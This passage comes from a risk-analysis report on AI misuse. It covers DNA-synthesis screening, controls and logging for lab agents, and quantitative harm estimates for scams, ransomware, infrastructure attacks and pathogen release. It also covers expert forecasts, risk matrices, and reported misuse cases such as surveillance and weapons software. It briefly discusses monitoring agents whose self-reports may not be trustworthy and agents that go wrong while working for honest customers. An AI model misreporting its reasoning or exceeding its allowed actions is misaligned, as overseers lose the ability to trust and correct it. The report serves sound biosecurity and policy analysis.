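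Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies, which can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes this screening a condition of federal funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, explains the rules. Recipients of federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders above a short minimum length and report any that raise concern. The policy also bars benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, from running any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

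A researcher who violates the screening requirement can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution, which gives universities a strong incentive to comply. Privately funded companies and individuals have no such obligation, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole US market.

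Other gaps would remain even then. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the journal Science that the policy covers new synthesisers but not the many already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without making it from scratch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has to write the standards and test the screening systems quickly, without guaranteed funding. The next president could also change the policy.

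Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, aims for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). Even if 80% did so, a buyer who knew which providers skipped the checks could order from one of those. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public disclosures to leave buyers unsure which providers might let a dangerous order through.

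Because DNA companies sell across borders, national rules can also affect other countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep access to the US market. This could spread screening faster than a treaty, but only if the US requirement covers enough buyers to make adopting the standards worth the cost.

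Cloud laboratories have no equivalent rule. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* notes that remote access makes sophisticated experiments easier for non-experts, and that current biosecurity policy does not address the resulting dual-use concerns. A laboratory can choose to verify its customers, ask what an experiment is for and refuse work it doesn't understand. These checks are most useful against malicious customers and do little about an agent that goes wrong while working for an honest one.

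For that case, limits on what the agent can order are more useful. The software check in the Ginkgo project tested whether the robots could carry out a design, not whether the design was dangerous. But GPT-5 could choose only from a fixed list of ingredients, and people had to buy anything new that it suggested. Such a list takes little effort, and nobody has to guess the agent's intentions. It works less well in research that needs unfamiliar materials, where somebody has to judge each request.

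A person could in principle have approved every plate in that project, but only with a brief check of each mixture. GPT-5 designed 480 plates in six months, or fewer than three a day, so at 15 minutes per plate a reviewer would have spent about 40 minutes a day. Each plate held about 60 different mixtures, which leaves 15 seconds for each. A reviewer could spot an ingredient that didn't belong, but probably not a harmful purpose spread over several plates. The Frontier Model Forum recommends human review for higher-risk work, together with access limits and logging, which makes more sense than asking someone to approve everything.

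Logs are the control most likely to reveal a project split into harmless-looking pieces, if someone can compare records from different companies. The Forum points out that the warning signs may be spread across an agent's code, its use of tools and the data it looks up, so monitoring designed for chatbot conversations would miss them. Records also help establish who was responsible, which *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes as unclear when agents work across several institutions. GPT-5's notebook entries were useful to the scientists, but they were the model's own account of its reasoning, so an investigator would do better to start with the robots' record of what they mixed. For a contagious pathogen, that record would need to trigger an alarm while the work was under way, because an investigation after a release could identify the culprit but would not stop the spread.

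## Estimating how likely each harm is

On severity alone, the release of a pathogen ranks far above a phone scam. To compare their expected harm, an analyst also has to know how often people attempt each one and how often they succeed:

harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the estimated harm with AI minus the estimated harm without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI can draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

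Suppose that without AI, impostors make 100,000 scam calls a year, one call in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $4,000. The harm is $400,000. With AI, they make a million calls a year, and one in 2,000 succeeds. The harm is now $2 million, so AI adds $1.6 million even though each call is half as likely to work.

The harm that would have occurred without AI is usually harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what the same criminals would have done with other tools. For example, if human callers would have stolen half of the $893 million in AI-related fraud reported by the FBI even without AI, then AI added about $450 million in losses.

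### Counts, experiments and guesses

| Threat | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unwanted calls | Estimated from call data for all robocalls; guessed for AI calls | Matters little, since even a declined call is a nuisance | Guessed (seconds lost, and their price) |
| B: cloned-voice scam | Guessed | Measured with recordings; guessed for real calls | Counted from complaints about phone fraud in general |
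| C: data theft and extortion | Partly counted, from reported cases | Measured on simulated networks; guessed for real ones | Partly counted |
| D: attack on an essential service | Guessed from a few past cases | Measured on a small simulated industrial system; guessed for real ones | Counted for a few very large attacks |
| E: release of a pathogen | Guessed | Measured for separate laboratory tasks; guessed for the whole project | Estimated from natural epidemics |

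The estimates rely increasingly on guesswork from A to E, partly because researchers can't run the experiments that would replace it. They can play a scam recording to volunteers, but they can't shut down a working hospital or ask novices to make a dangerous virus.

Severe harms are also rare, so past records set only loose limits on how likely they are. As far as anyone knows, nobody has deliberately caused a large epidemic since the Second World War. If the yearly chance had been constant at about 3.7%, there would have been only a 5% chance of going 80 years without such an epidemic, so the record is good evidence that a constant yearly chance would have to be lower. But the record fits a chance of 1% about as well as one of 0.001%, and it comes almost entirely from years when attackers had no AI to help them.

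### A chain of five steps

A serious attack usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to complete them all. If an analyst estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, multiplying the estimates gives the chance of the whole attack. Here is an invented chain in which the fifth step is by far the hardest:

| | Steps 1–4, each | Step 5 | Whole chain | Compared with no AI |
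|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 1% | 0.06% | 1× |
| AI helps with four steps | 90% | 1% | 0.66% | 10.5× |
| AI helps with all five | 90% | 50% | 33% | 525× |

Help with four steps makes the attack about ten times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success stays below 1%, because an attack can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. Help with the fifth step, the hardest, multiplies the chance by another 50. A long list of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless someone has also looked for required tasks that it can't do.

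The tenfold increase still matters if the harm is large enough. If one group a year attempts an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage, help with the four easier steps raises the expected harm from about $63 million to $656 million a year.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that many biosecurity experts compared the barriers to an attack to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing one barrier matters less when the others are strong, but removing several has a multiplied effect.

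### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack can badly understate the risk when the same attackers tend to succeed at every step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 50% per step, and multiplying that over five steps gives 3%. But skilled attackers complete all five steps 59% of the time, so about 30% of all attackers succeed. The 50% average is wrong after the first step because nine out of ten attackers who pass that step are skilled, which raises the chance of passing the second to 82%.

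Attackers can also retry a single step until it works, if a failed attempt does little to set them back and nobody notices. This is often realistic for a computer intrusion, where an agent can keep trying all night, but less so for laboratory work, where attempts use up materials and people lose patience. Righetti estimates that among people who put at least a month into making a biological weapon, only 16% would persist for six months and 8% for a year, plausibly because there are easier ways to do harm.

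Those easier ways complicate the calculation too. If an attacker can use either of two independent routes, with chances of 1% and 5%, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95%

An AI system that doubles the chance of harm by the harder route barely changes the total chance of harm. Blocking the easier route may also achieve less than it seems to if attackers put more effort into the harder route or switch to a different crime.

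The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success give an overall chance of 11%, so someone who keeps dividing an attack into smaller steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Murray and colleagues point out that smaller steps are easier to estimate and reveal more about where defences would help, but that a detailed chain inevitably misses some of the ways an attack could happen. An expert asked for the chance of a larger step may take the missing ways into account without listing them.

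### A model of ransomware against smaller companies

The most detailed published attempt to apply this method to cyber crime comes from the same group, at the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack. One is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, used against small and medium-sized companies by gangs of about ten people. Their estimate without AI is:

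10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Recovery accounts for $650,000 of the cost per successful attack. The ransom adds only $165,000, because the researchers assume that 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000. As a check, they scaled the gangs' ransom income up to an estimated 3,000 people in the trade, which gave about $600 million a year. This is reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024, but the check tests only the ransom income, and the 3,000 is itself an estimate.

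The effect of AI is much less certain. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Because this took so much of their time, they covered only the ransomware case. For the other eight cases, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts.

With the AI of October 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine cases. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder such attackers, but part of the fall came from their narrower ranges, which left out some of the very large losses in the original estimates.

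In the ransomware case, where people and simulated experts both gave estimates, people expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. The simulated experts' range for the number of gangs was itself wide, from about 4 to 58. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their model leaves out how defenders might respond, and the AI it describes is now more than a year old.

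The method's main value is that critics can disagree with one number at a time. Someone who thinks AI will double the attacks per gang, and change nothing else, gets an estimate of $204 million a year. Reviewers can also catch mistakes in the inputs. In a test of the method, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. However, the test involved only one expert, and cybersecurity has more data than most fields.

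### What 272 experts expected

Surveys can cover far more risks than detailed models can. Saeri and colleagues questioned their 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from one another with less pressure to agree with the most senior person.

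For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of the MIT severity scale, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, one with no new measures against AI risks and one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new measures. They gave the category that combines weapons and cyberattacks, which includes threats D and E, a 21.0% chance without new measures and 12% with them. The margin of error for the 21.0% estimate, from 15.1% to 27.5%, is the uncertainty in the group's average, not the range of the experts' individual answers.

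The category of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which includes threat B, was not among the five most severe risks. Its average severity was therefore at most 3.44 out of 5, the score of the fifth-ranked risk. The experts still gave it, like every other risk on the list, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with the extra measures in place.

### Reasons to doubt the percentages

A risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level for any of ten types of harm, including $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy. A catastrophe given a one-in-five chance of happening within five years could therefore involve no mass death. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion when they tested the survey, because some risks already did more damage than that every year.

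An expert could also reasonably have added up five years of losses, since MIT FutureTech says experts were asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would pass $100 billion. The AI-related part would have to average about 22 times its 2025 level to pass that total alone, but losses in other countries and unreported losses would count too. Fraud could therefore reach the catastrophic level without any single catastrophic event.

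The choice of participants may have raised the figures as well. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 took part, and others volunteered. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take part. Participants also rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

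People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. An expert who has 100 points to distribute and thinks an outcome has a 0.1% chance will probably give it 0 or 1, and 1 is ten times too high. The study then reports averages, which a minority can raise considerably. If four experts in five say 5% and the fifth says 85%, the average is 21%.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse outcome. One set the threshold at 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the MIT scale.

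The 18 risks also can't simply be combined, because several could come from the same event and the experts never estimated the combined chance. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The ratings are more useful for comparing risks, although the top three all have the same average severity, 3.49.

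### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Narrower questions are less open to different readings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various developments would change that chance.

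| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

The last estimate is based on stronger protections than exist today. The new US screening rule covers only federally funded buyers, and anyone can download capable open models.

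Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a risk of 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

A later survey casts doubt on that reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts from 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, made after o3 had matched the virologists on the test. Their median estimate of the probability of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. This group may have been less worried than the earlier one, or may not have known about o3's result. But people may also overestimate how much a single test result will change their minds.

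The answers varied widely around the median, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The question also covered accidents, such as a laboratory leak, so the chance of a deliberate release (threat E) should be lower.

The same 77 people forecast the results of the trial with 153 novices. They predicted a completion rate of 27% for the AI group, but the actual rate was 5.2%. The superforecasters came closest, at 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 40%, although the groups were too small to show that superforecasters are generally better at this. The two surveys suggest that people underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

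Righetti's model covers an even narrower threat, an epidemic that one to five people cause on purpose and that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six inputs. Righetti considers the evidence good for how many people an epidemic might kill and how many people have the relevant education and money. He considers it weak for how many of the latter could make a virus, how many would try, and how likely the virus is to spread.

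Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance a year at present levels of skill (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%). If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan an attack, the chance would rise to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because he assumes that people with less training are less likely to try.

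Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti used the institute's survey to help set his inputs, so the agreement with that survey is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### Stating a range and revising it

No one knows enough to justify a single number such as 0.3%. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes. A usable estimate must also include the event, the period and the assumptions, as in "a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% a year, with a best guess of 0.15%, for a deliberate epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, started by at most five people without further help from AI".

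Ranges for separate inputs have to be combined with care. If attempts, success and harm could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, multiplying the three highest values gives an answer 27 times the best guess. But it is unlikely that all three are at their highest together. For independent errors of this kind, the combined factor is closer to:

3^√3 ≈ 6.7

Analysts usually use a computer to draw a random value for each input many thousands of times and record the spread of the results. If the same optimistic expert supplied all three inputs, the errors aren't independent, so a wider range is safer.

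The middle of a wide range can also be the wrong estimate to use. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.1%, but the average is 0.505%, about five times as high. Expected harm depends on the average, so the high end of the range usually accounts for most of it.

It is best to decide in advance what would change an estimate, because afterwards people can explain away almost any result. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how they would react to a repeat of the novice trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others, the median forecast for an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. When the forecasters learned the results of the original trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to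 0.2%, which was sensible given that this was one small trial and its models were already ageing.

Other good reasons to revise an estimate are a new generation of AI models, a real attack, a change in the law or a failed prediction. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cyber crime and yearly losses stay flat, Murray and colleagues would review its inputs.

For scams and nuisance calls, new data arrive often enough to justify revising the estimate every few months. Years without a pathogen release, however, provide little evidence of how likely one is. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a release is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. After ten years without one, the odds in favour of the lower figure would have moved only from 50:50 to 52:48. Laboratory trials and tests of new models can change the estimate much sooner.

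## Putting the threat models in order: a worked ranking

People who agree on every estimate can still disagree about which threat to rank first, because they have different aims and so need different ranking rules. A finance ministry may care most about average yearly losses, a civil defence agency about the worst case, an AI company about the harm its products add, and a charitable funder about how much harm its next dollar can prevent.

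### Four rules

Ranking by expected harm counts both ordinary losses and the small chance of a very large one. For an organisation that faces many separate risks every year, it also reasonably estimates the long-run average loss. But that average may depend on the rarest and least certain outcomes. When Murray and colleagues combined nine experts' estimates of AI-assisted ransomware, a few huge losses pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

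Ranking by the chance of a catastrophe compares threats only by how often they would pass a set threshold, such as the $100 billion or one million deaths at the top of the MIT scale. The argument for this rule is that a country can recover from many moderate losses but perhaps not from one enormous one. However, an epidemic that killed 900,000 people would not count if the threshold were a million deaths.

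Ranking threats by the expected harm that AI adds suits decisions about AI, because restricting a model does not prevent crimes that people would commit without it. Murray and colleagues separate three ways in which AI can add harm. *Volume uplift* is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, and *efficacy uplift* is the same ratio for the chance that an attack succeeds. *Target uplift*, the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims, has no simple formula. If AI doubled the number of attacks and made each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the harm would triple, assuming each success did the same damage. Extra attempts per attacker were not the largest contributor to the change in risk in any of their nine scenarios. Most of these estimates came from simulated experts, which predicted that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would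 hold attackers back, so AI agents may not increase crime as much as their speed would lead us to expect.

Ranking by harm averted per dollar is the only one of the four rules that directly answers the question of where to spend money:

harm averted per dollar = expected harm × share that the defence prevents ÷ cost of the defence

This rule favours harms that are cheap to prevent, even mild ones. Good data for it are scarce. One source is Operation Level Up, in which the FBI contacts people while they are falling for cryptocurrency investment fraud. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the operation has warned more than 8,000 victims since 2024 and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or roughly $62,500 per victim. If it cost $20 million, it would have saved $25 for every dollar spent. But the $500 million must be an estimate,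 since nobody can observe what the victims would have lost without the warning.

### The five threats in one table

So that the threats can be compared, every figure here covers one year in the United States, except the chance of a catastrophe, which covers events anywhere.

- A (unwanted calls): AI agents place 5% of unwanted robocalls and waste $80 million of people's time.
- B (cloned-voice scam): victims lose $5 million. PPC Land puts reported losses from distress scams with a cloned voice at just over that amount.
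- C (data theft and extortion): organisations lose $435 million, the figure that IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, lists for data breaches in 2025.
- D (attack on an essential service): the loss is $440 million. The Change Healthcare attack accounts for $310 million of this, if its cost is spread over ten years, and deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware account for the rest.
- E (release of a pathogen): the loss is $1.2 billion. Righetti's model implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which at a 0.15% yearly chance comes to 2,100 expected deaths a year worldwide. About 4% of the world's people live in the US, so its share would be 85 deaths, at $14.2 million each.

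The other columns depend on guesses. For the harm AI adds, suppose that half of A and B would have happened anyway in another form, that AI accounts for a fifth of C and a twentieth of D, and that it raises the chance of E by a tenth. For the last column, suppose that spending $10 million a year on defence would prevent 25% of A, 50% of B, 5% of C, 10% of D or 1% of E.

| Threat | Expected harm | Yearly chance of one event above $100 billion | Expected harm added by AI | Harm averted per dollar |
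|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unwanted calls | $80M (4th) | Near zero (joint last) | $40M (3rd) | $2.00 (3rd) |
| B: cloned-voice scam | $5M (5th) | Near zero (joint last) | $2.5M (5th) | $0.25 (5th) |
| C: data theft and extortion | $435M (3rd) | Under 0.1% (3rd) | $87M (2nd) | $2.20 (2nd) |
| D: attack on an essential service | $440M (2nd) | 1% (1st) | $22M (4th) | $4.40 (1st) |
| E: release of a pathogen | $1.2B (1st) | 0.15% (2nd) | $120M (1st) | $1.20 (4th) |

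The table is a worked example, not a forecast. C ranks above A, and A above B, under every rule that separates them, and this is probably the table's most reliable result. Most of the disagreement is about D and E.

E ranks first on expected harm, but the 90% range of Righetti's estimate is $160 million to $11 billion, and at the bottom of that range E would fall below both C and D. The gap between C and D is far too small to be meaningful.

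D ranks first for the chance of a catastrophe mainly because the threshold is in dollars. The 1% is a rough extrapolation from NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion. If attacks of that size happen once in ten years, and attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare, an attack costing more than $100 billion has a 1% chance each year. If the threshold were one million deaths, E would rank first and the chances for the other four would be close to zero.

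D drops to fourth when ranked by the harm AI adds, because there is little sign so far that agents have helped anyone shut down an essential service. E's first place depends entirely on the guess that AI raises the chance of a release by a tenth. If AI doesn't raise that chance yet, which is still possible given the results of the trial with 153 novices, E falls to last. In Righetti's scenario, where AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus, the added harm is $6.8 billion a year in the US alone.

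The choice of whose lives to count affects the last column most. A US agency might count only American deaths, in which case spending on E returns $1.20 per dollar. An AI company with customers in many countries doesn't have the same reason to ignore deaths abroad. Worldwide, preventing 1% of E is worth $300 million a year, or $30 per dollar spent. That would move E from fourth place to first, unless counting worldwide harm raised the returns for the other threats just as much.

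B ranks low partly because it is narrow. It accounts for less than 1% of the $893 million in AI-related fraud losses, while investment scams account for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. If B covered all AI-related fraud, it would rank second on expected harm. B would also rise somewhat if the dollar totals gave extra weight to losses by people with little money.

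### How likely would a pathogen release have to be?

Since the chance of E is so uncertain, it helps to turn the calculation round and ask how high the chance would have to be for E to match a more familiar harm:

break-even chance = yearly harm from the familiar threat ÷ harm from one rare event

At $14.2 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $14.2 trillion. A release that killed a million people would therefore do as much expected harm each year as the $893 million in AI-related fraud reported to the FBI if its yearly chance were about 1 in 16,000, or about 1 in 15,000 at $13 million per life. Anyone who thinks such a release is more likely than that should expect it to do more harm, on average, than all the reported fraud.

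The FBI has said that its AI-related figures may be too low, so the calculation is worth repeating with higher ones:

| Yearly scam losses | Break-even chance of a million-death event |
|---|---|
| $893 million: AI-related losses reported to the FBI | 1 in 16,000 |
| $1.3 billion: if unreported losses are mostly small | 1 in 11,000 |
| $8.9 billion: if victims report one dollar in ten | 1 in 1,600 |
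| $20.9 billion: all internet crime reported to the FBI | 1 in 680 |

These comparisons are not quite fair, because a release could happen without AI, so both sides should count only the harm AI adds. If AI added only half of the $893 million, it would have to raise the yearly chance of a million-death event by 1 in 32,000, or about 0.003 percentage points, to do as much harm through a release. That is about one fiftieth of Righetti's 0.15%, which also covers somewhat smaller epidemics. Nobody can measure the chance of a release precisely enough to detect such a small change.

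The comparison also sets American scam losses against deaths all over the world. If 4% of the million deaths were in the US, they would come to $568 billion, and the break-even chance would rise from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 640. That is very close to Righetti's estimate. The case for putting pathogens far ahead of scams is therefore much stronger for someone who counts everyone's deaths than for someone who counts only Americans'. (Counting scam losses in other countries would close part of the gap.)

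### Risk matrices and their faults

Many organisations skip these calculations and use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a label such as "low" or "high", and an assessor assigns each threat to a cell. The World Health Organization uses matrices for urgent public health events, and Britain's health service has its own version. Matrices are quick to use, and people from different professions can fill them in together.

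Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identified four faults. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks share a cell. It can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Its categories are a poor guide to spending, and different people may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

A risk matrix can easily put threats in reverse order. For example, a matrix might have two levels each for likelihood and loss, with 50% or more counting as a high likelihood and $50 million or more as a high loss. A threat is a low risk if both are low and a medium risk if only one is high.

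| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | $40M | Low | $16M |
| Y | 5% | $80M | Medium | $4M |
| Z | 90% | $5M | Medium | $4.5M |

The matrix ranks X last, although X's expected loss is more than three times that of either of the other threats. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random ranking when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, as they are on the ladder from A to E.

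It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested for the problem using 12 infections associated with blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, although the risks it rated "low" differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found a reversal only after adding four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. The matrix rated two of these above a real virus whose calculated risk was at least six times theirs.

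Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. This seems reasonable, though their test was mild. They had to judge severity themselves, in steps of ten, so their "calculated" risks were also partly opinion.

Levels that rise by a constant factor reduce the problem but don't remove it. If each level on both scales is ten times the one below, and the rating depends on the sum of the two levels, a threat can rank below another even though its expected harm is almost ten times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such ratings with numerical ranges and probability distributions. That is good advice for A to C, where there are some data. For E the numbers would still be guesses, but a range from 0.02% to 1.4% shows readers how uncertain the guess is, which "unlikely" does not.

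Scores out of ten have similar faults. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin scores disaster scenarios separately for likelihood and for the chance that they would permanently ruin humanity's future. Martin describes the scores as initial intuitions meant to help choose research topics, which is a sensible use. Multiplying them to get expected harm would be a mistake, because a scenario that scores 10 is not necessarily ten times as likely as one that scores 1.

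### How a 2020 ranking of AI crimes has aged

One of the best-known rankings of AI-enabled crimes came from University College London in 2020. It was based on a two-day workshop in February 2019 with 31 people from universities, companies, the police and other public bodies. Working in small groups and looking up to 15 years ahead, they rated each crime on how much harm it would do, how much criminals would profit, how achievable it would be and how hard it would be to defeat. For each criterion, they arranged the crimes on a grid with few places at the ends and many in the middle, so they had to decide which crimes stood out.

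The organisers averaged the groups' ratings for 18 types of crime and combined them:

threat score = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

A crime therefore had to be both feasible and damaging to score highly. If its harm and profit added up to 4 but its achievability and difficulty of defeat added up to −1, its score was −1. Expected harm differs because enormous severity can make up for a tiny likelihood. The grids also ran only from −3 to +3, so they couldn't show that one crime might be a million times as harmful as another. This limit matters less for the 18 crimes, which did not include biological attacks, than it would for A to E.

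| Crime | Rating in 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | Highest of all | Criminals clone voices and sell kits that automate calls, though reported losses from cloned relatives are small |
| Tailored phishing | High | Criminals and state spies use AI to research targets and run campaigns |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | One criminal with an agent extorted at least 17 organisations |
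| AI-written fake news | High | Propagandists mass-produce it, with uncertain effects |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No wave of attacks |
| Cyber attacks that use machine learning | Medium | Agents do most of the work in some intrusions |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Governments use AI to watch large populations |

The workshop was right to worry about crimes that AI lets people repeat cheaply. Its clearest mistake was placing cyber attacks in the middle group. Participants thought these attacks would be harmful and profitable but were less sure that criminals could carry them out. The formula ranked the attacks lower because of that doubt and included no way to raise them as models improved. A ranking that depends on what is currently feasible needs regular revision.

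Participants rated stalking low for a different reason. They considered it very damaging to the victim, but thought it couldn't really be done at scale. That was reasonable for stalking by a jealous former partner, but they didn't anticipate that a government could use the same technology to stalk many people.

### Surveillance, propaganda and weapons software

Anthropic describes a case in Mali that has no obvious place in the ranking. One person, probably an independent consultant in the capital, used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It could recognise people by voice when they changed SIM cards, infer secret meetings and write a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, the dossier tool did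 not require a warrant. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures.

Such a system can do great harm without anyone losing money, so a ranking in dollars puts it near zero. If it works as designed, it would reach at least level 4 for privacy on the MIT scale, which places it above a hospital shutdown that kills 50 patients. Neither ranking is very satisfying. Much of the harm falls on people who stop phoning a journalist or going to meetings, and there may be no record of what they would otherwise have done.

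The harm AI added is also hard to estimate. Mali could have hired engineers or bought a commercial system, so AI may only have made the platform cheaper and available sooner. Defence is difficult too, because the culprit is the government that would normally enforce the law. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account interrupted further development but did not switch off the platform, which runs on local AI models.

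Influence operations, by contrast, produce output that is easy to count but effects that are hard to measure. Anthropic rates them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread. It put a Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian elections in Category Two, meaning the content was on several platforms but there was no evidence that it had reached real communities. The platform ran about 1,000 fake accounts and had profiles of voters in all 222 constituencies. Its dashboards showed millions of views and likes, but Anthropic could not verify them, and even accurate view counts would not measure how many people, if any, changed their vote.

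Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of comparing different kinds of harm when they ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their scale doesn't settle this, so anyone dividing a budget still has to decide.

Weapons software is also hard to rank because the harm depends on what an army or armed group later decides to do with it. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, and there is no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. A working missile could kill anywhere from zero to hundreds of people, depending on the course of the war. People may also disagree about whether some weapons work is a harm at all, since a weapon that threatens one country may help defend another.

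Fitting these three cases into the order from A to E would be more misleading than useful. It is better to keep a second list for harms to rights, democracy and peace, describe each harm in its own terms, and compare the two lists only when a decision requires it. For example, a company might have to decide whether its next five investigators should look for surveillance platforms or for data thieves. That would still take a value judgement, but the company would be comparing two specific uses of the same staff rather than trying to measure the value of freedom.

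The two lists can also conflict. Martin points out that surveillance introduced for a good reason, such as stopping terrorists from using dangerous AI, could gradually expand to other purposes. A measure that lowers the risk of E might therefore increase the kind of harm seen in Mali.

### When a small harm leads to a larger one

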